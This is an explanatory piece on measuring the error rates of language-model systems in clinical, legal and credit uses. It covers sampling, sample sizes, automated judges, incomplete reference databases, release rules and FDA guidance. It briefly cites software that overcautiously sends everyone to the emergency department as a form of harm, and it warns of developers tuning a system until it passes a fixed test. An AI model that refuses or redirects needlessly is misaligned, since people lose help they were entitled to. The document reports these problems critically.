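Reviewers and citation checkers catch only some errors, so an organisation needs to estimate how many wrong answers will get past all its controls. A published error rate is a poor substitute for the organisation's own test, because it was measured on other questions and documents, often using a different definition of error. The test also has to cover the whole system as staff will use it, including the prompt, documents and threshold, because many errors begin in retrieval.

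### What counts as one error

An error rate of 2% could refer to claims, answers or whole documents. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33% chance of containing at least one wrong claim. In practice errors cluster, because one bad passage can make several claims wrong, so the share of affected answers is probably lower. If every error fell in an answer where every claim was wrong, that share would be 2%.

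The best unit for counting errors is whatever the user acts on. For a pharmacist, that may be the prescription. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose the *consequential claim*, a statement whose truth could plausibly change what the user does, such as when to file or whether to seek a lawyer. In a tool for lawyers, a statement counts if it would need a cited authority in a memo. Counting only these claims prevents true but useless background from lowering the measured error rate.

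Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Liu and colleagues did not grade the severity of the ten hallucinations that remained in their prescription checker, so a needless warning would count the same as a dangerous dose. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest three grades of risk: low for background claims, medium for claims that affect planning or preparing documents, and high for claims about matters such as deadlines, eligibility, detention or irreversible steps.

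The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a similar scheme in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. The scheme grades a software function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, gives some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, even though both only provide information. Excess caution can also count as harm, for instance if the software sends everyone to the emergency department.

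Combining the grades into one weighted score can let many harmless answers offset a dangerous one. Taranukhin and Shwartz avoid this with vetoes written down before the test. On a high-risk question, an answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for how it handled the question, however good the rest is. A separate limit for each grade has much the same effect and is easier to explain to whoever approves the system.

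### Choosing the test questions

A random sample of real questions is the right starting point, but it can easily miss rare and dangerous cases. Liu and colleagues drew their 213 prescriptions at random, and none contained a clinically significant drug interaction. If one prescription in 500 has such an interaction, a sample of 213 will contain none about 65% of the time. A hospital therefore has to add such cases deliberately.

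Deliberately adding test questions from one group distorts the overall error rate, which must then be reweighted to match actual use. Suppose patients with kidney disease ask 10% of the questions a hospital's system receives but make up half of a 1,000-question test. If the system gets 10% of their questions wrong and 2% of everyone else's, the raw error rate is 6%. Weighted by actual use, it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. The hospital should also report the 10% rate, because that is the rate patients with kidney disease face.

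The test also needs questions that the documents can't answer. Testers can take these from the log of questions that staff had to look up elsewhere, or create them by removing the relevant document from the collection, as Fischer and colleagues did with biology papers. Taranukhin and Shwartz also recommend near-miss pairs, which are questions that differ only in a fact that changes the answer, such as the opposing party in their question about appeal deadlines. A system that gives the same answer to both questions has probably matched the topic without applying the rule.

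The test should include long conversations because Jung and colleagues showed that support for an answer can collapse after ten exchanges. A tester can insert questions with known answers at different points in real conversations and compare the results with those for the same questions asked alone, ideally using many questions and many conversations. The FDA paper also lists paraphrases, the order of the inputs, dialects and levels of literacy among the things to vary.

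### Reporting errors and abstentions together

Suppose a test has 900 questions that the documents can answer and 100 that they can't. These figures are invented:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| Wrong answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Abstention | 130 | 90 | 220 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 78%, selective risk is 30 / 780 = 3.8%, and false abstention is 130 / 900 = 14%. If any one of these were left out, a vendor could improve the other two by making it worse. The breakdown by column also matters because coverage and selective risk depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share is 30% instead of 10%, and the system behaves as before within each column, coverage falls to 63% and selective risk nearly doubles, to 7.2%.

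If the threshold has an error target, the report should compare that target with the error rate the system achieved. Phillips and colleagues do this with *target calibration error*, the average absolute difference between the two across targets from 5% to 30%. This average is useful for comparing confidence scores, but it is too coarse for a release decision because it treats 3 points above the target the same as 3 points below. The error rate achieved at the one target in use is more informative.

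### How many cases a test needs

Liu and colleagues found 10 errors in 213 prescriptions, a rate of 4.7%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2.3% to 8.5%, slightly wider than the approximate one given earlier. A hospital that wanted a rate below 5% could not tell from this test whether the true rate was that low.

Finding no errors at all proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is *R*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *R*)<sup>n</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

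$$(1-R)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the true rate could still be 3%, and it takes about 3,000 clean cases to show a rate below 0.1%. Each error found raises the number:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
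| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A good system can also fail a test that is only just large enough. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the system has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The organisation should therefore allow for a few errors and fix the number of cases in advance, because adding more after each disappointing result makes a pass by chance more likely.

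Comparing two systems takes large samples too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 5%, a buyer needs about 1,500 questions per system if the two systems get different questions. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

All of these figures assume independent cases, and 100 runs of one question are not independent. If the guideline's table confuses the retriever, it will probably confuse it in every run. A standard correction for repeated measurements gives the effective number of cases,

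$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of runs of each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree.

The test of PEACH, the Singapore hospital's chatbot, had 80 cases with three runs each. If the correlation between runs of the same case (ρ) were 0.8, the 240 answers would provide as much information as about 92 independent ones. For Jung and colleagues' single question, even a correlation of 0.5 would make 100 runs equivalent to only about two cases as evidence about other questions. Claims within one answer and questions within one conversation can be correlated too. A simple remedy is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole questions or conversations instead of single claims.

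Running each question three to five times is still worthwhile because it shows which answers are unstable. Jung and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that its output would be the same each time. Yet the judge rejected 5 of the 100 runs with no earlier conversation. Some of that variation may come from the judge, but a tester who ran the question once would most likely have recorded no failure.

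### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Few organisations can have experts mark thousands of answers, so they use an automated judge, which makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it passes. If the true error rate is π, the judge will flag

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

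and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of correct ones (its specificity). If it flags 5% of all answers, the estimated error rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Of 1,000 answers, about 26 are wrong, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 correct answers, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

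When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.97, the estimate would be 5.1%, and with 0.95 it would be zero. If an organisation tested the judge on 300 answers known to be correct and the judge wrongly flagged nine, the 95% interval for the specificity would be roughly 0.944 to 0.986. From that uncertainty alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. If the formula gives a negative result, either the assumed specificity is too low for the data or random variation has outweighed a small error rate.

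It is often better to have experts read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In the example, they would read 50 flagged answers and find about 21 real errors. They would then have to estimate how many errors remain in the 950 answers that the judge passed, where the true number is about 5. If they read 300 of those answers and found no errors, the 950 could still contain up to about nine. This takes more work than the formula, but it doesn't rely on accuracy figures measured on other answers, which may not carry over to a new model or subject.

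Taranukhin and Shwartz want an expert to confirm every verdict on high-risk legal claims, because automated judges tend to fail in the same ways as the models they evaluate. Under the FDA paper, as Innolitics quotes it, judges should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, including when the judge is itself a language model.

### When the reference is incomplete

A consistent marking program can still give a very inaccurate error rate if its reference is missing entries. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) demonstrated this with citations to Ukrainian statutes. Four commercial models answered 100 legal questions, and a program counted each article they cited as a hallucination if it was not in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited.

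Ovcharov checked the same answers against two versions of the database. When checked against the smaller version, which dated from May 2026 and was built from about 467,000 citation records, the models appeared to hallucinate 15–21% of their citations. The rate fell to 0.1–1.1% with the larger version, rebuilt about ten weeks later from the same national court registry using 331 million records. The higher figures had looked credible partly because they were close to the 17–33% that Magesh and colleagues found in American legal tools, although those were shares of answers, not citations.

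A separate register of legislation showed that the larger database's result was closer to the truth. Ovcharov checked 54 citations that the smaller database had flagged in a fifth system's answers, and all were real articles. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences, cited in answer to a question about that liability. The larger database flagged only four citations. Two had numbers beyond the end of the code they named, one was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed article.

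The two databases also differed in the types of law they covered. To isolate the effect of size, Ovcharov simulated smaller versions of the large one by removing records at random. At the size of the old database, the simulated scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the old scores on average. Scores settled within 5 points of their final values only once the database had about 9.6 million records.

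Real citations missing from the reference lower the program's specificity, so the same correction applies. If 1% of citations are invented and the reference lacks 15% of the real ones, the program will flag 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%, of all citations. A tester can estimate the missing share by looking up a few hundred citations known to be real and counting how many the reference lacks.

The low rates measure only whether the cited article exists, not whether it supports the claim or is still in force. The 100 questions showed no reliable difference between any two of the four models with either database. The fifth system, a product of Ovcharov's own company, ranked first on the smaller database, partly because it retrieved from the same registry that supplied the reference. A vendor's test against its own collection deserves suspicion for the same reason. Ovcharov's product also gave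 no citation in 21 of its 100 answers, compared with 6–9 for the other models.

Nobody can repeat the original marking, because routine maintenance overwrote the smaller database. Anyone who tests a system should keep a dated copy of the reference along with the answers.

### From an error rate to a number of errors

An annual estimate makes the rate easier to judge. Suppose a system receives 100,000 questions a year and answers 80% of them, 3% of its answers are wrong, and users catch 70% of those errors before acting on them:

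$$100{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.03 \times (1 - 0.70) = 720$$

That leaves 720 uncaught errors a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Lower value | Uncaught errors | Higher value | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (80%) | 60% | 540 | 95% | 855 |
| Wrong among answered (3%) | 1% | 240 | 5% | 1,200 |
| Errors caught (70%) | 50% | 1,200 | 90% | 240 |

The total ranges from 60, with all three at their most favourable values, to 2,375, with all three at their least favourable. Coverage seems to matter least, but raising it usually means accepting less certain answers, which also raises the error rate. The 3% error rate is also uncertain. If it came from 15 errors in 500 answers, its 95% confidence interval alone would put the total between roughly 400 and 1,200.

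Someone still has to answer the 20,000 withheld questions, which are probably harder than average, and will make some errors and take some time. A full estimate adds those errors and then splits the total by severity. If 5% of the 720 uncaught errors were serious, the organisation should expect 36 serious ones a year.

The catch rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because people tend to measure each control separately and then multiply the miss rates. Suppose a test set contains 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. An automatic checker catches all the obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, or 80 in total. A reviewer, tested separately on the same set, catches 67 obvious errors and 3 subtle ones, or 70 in total. Multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate of 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% getting past both. But the checker leaves 20 errors, all subtle. If the reviewer catches a tenth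 of those, as in the separate test, 18 errors get through, three times the estimate.

Demir's legal experiment had the same pattern, with a second model repeating about half of the first one's wrong picks. In the annual estimate, a reviewer who caught 10% of the surviving errors instead of 70% would leave 2,160 uncaught. An organisation can measure how many such errors its reviewers catch by saving wrong answers that got past every automatic control, mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. It should do this in a trial, or stop any planted error the reviewers miss before it reaches a patient or a court.

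### Comparison with people working alone

Whether the estimated 720 errors are alarming or welcome depends on how many errors people would make without the system. Liu and colleagues measured this for prescriptions. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the 213 prescriptions in two batches, swapping batches and methods after two weeks, so each prescription had one review without the model and one with it. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

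Without the model, the pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions (55%). With it, they caught 61 (98%), and the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. The model alone flagged all 62, but it also flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of those false alarms and accepted the other 5. They also overrode one correct warning.

On this evidence, a checker that hallucinates in 4.7% of prescriptions can still make the whole process much safer, and a rule based only on the hallucination rate might have rejected it. But both pharmacists had only one or two years of experience, and senior staff would probably gain less. Problems were also unusually common in the sample. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the model's warnings were right at that frequency. They estimate that the share would fall to 35% if only 5% of prescriptions had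 a problem, which could lead pharmacists to ignore the warnings.

### Release rules for three systems

A release rule should be written down before anyone sees the results. The limits in these examples are illustrations, because the right limits depend on how much harm an error does and how well people perform without the system.

For a clinical system, the hospital might require no serious errors in 600 independent cases, which puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 0.5%. It might also require that clinicians miss fewer problems with the system than without it, both overall and in groups such as children and patients with kidney disease. The safest way to collect the cases is a silent test like PEACH's. The comparison with unaided clinicians needs a second stage, in which clinicians see and use the output. Liu and colleagues' checker could not yet meet these requirements, because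 nobody graded its errors.

Legal tests cost more per case. Taranukhin and Shwartz budget 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions in a narrow field, plus time to set up the sources. Even if none of the answers contained a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 1.2%. At the same number of hours per question, showing a rate below 0.1% would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. Few firms will pay for that, so a realistic rule would allow release for research but require a lawyer to read the source for every high-risk claim. The comparison group would be lawyers answering the same questions with their usual database, under the same time limit and marking.

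Credit letters are cheaper to mark, at least in part because a program can compare each letter with the stored reason codes, so a test of 3,000 letters is practical. The test files should include decoys, such as a recent late payment that did not cause the refusal. A lender that found no mismatches could put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.1%, or 100 false letters in every 100,000. People should check the program on a sample of letters, and the lender needs a separate test of whether the codes match the actual decisions. The natural comparison is with a fixed template. If the template never states a wrong reason, the lender needs some other benefit to justify the language model's added risk.

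### When to test again

Any change that calls for recalibrating a threshold, such as a new model, prompt, document collection or group of users, should also trigger a new test before release. HLTH (2026), reporting on the FDA paper, also lists changes to guardrails and interfaces. A new statute or guideline should trigger a new test even if the software stays the same, because the reference answers may now be wrong.

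A model's developer may change it without notice. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed test every night to detect this. Repeating the same questions is sensible here because any change in the answers is a warning. But if the system's developers keep adjusting it until it passes, the test can become a poor guide to how the system handles new questions. Part of the test should stay hidden from them, and some questions should be new each time.

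Reviewing a sample of live answers can find problems that no test anticipated, but small samples are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose a hospital checks 100 answers a month and investigates if it finds seven or more errors. With a true error rate of 3%, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate doubled to 6%, it would miss the change in about 60% of months. A sudden fall in coverage, a rise in complaints or a single serious error is often a quicker signal and should also trigger a retest.

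### What the FDA asks of clinical decision software

US law excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and give recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

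For the fourth criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users, the intended patients and the required inputs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the software, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether those results apply to their patients. The output should identify missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review this information.

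The guidance is not binding and sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size. Its examples of software outside device regulation include drug-interaction alerts based on current labelling, so an American hospital might be able to use a checker like Liu and colleagues' without any FDA review of its error rate. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients does count as a device. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, although the decision-support guidance issued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among existing policies.

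The August discussion paper comes much closer to a test procedure, but the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Developers would test the product as configured for use, first on standard questions and then, depending on the risk, on real patient data, in silent trials or in prospective studies. For open-ended answers, the paper suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that setting sample sizes will be the hard part, and the FDA has asked for advice on them.

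The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this. Live use supplies far more cases than a test before release, and more realistic ones, but they count as evidence only if someone checks them for errors, and patients bear the errors in the meantime. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before and has been reluctant to make them in practice. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, with widely differing advice.
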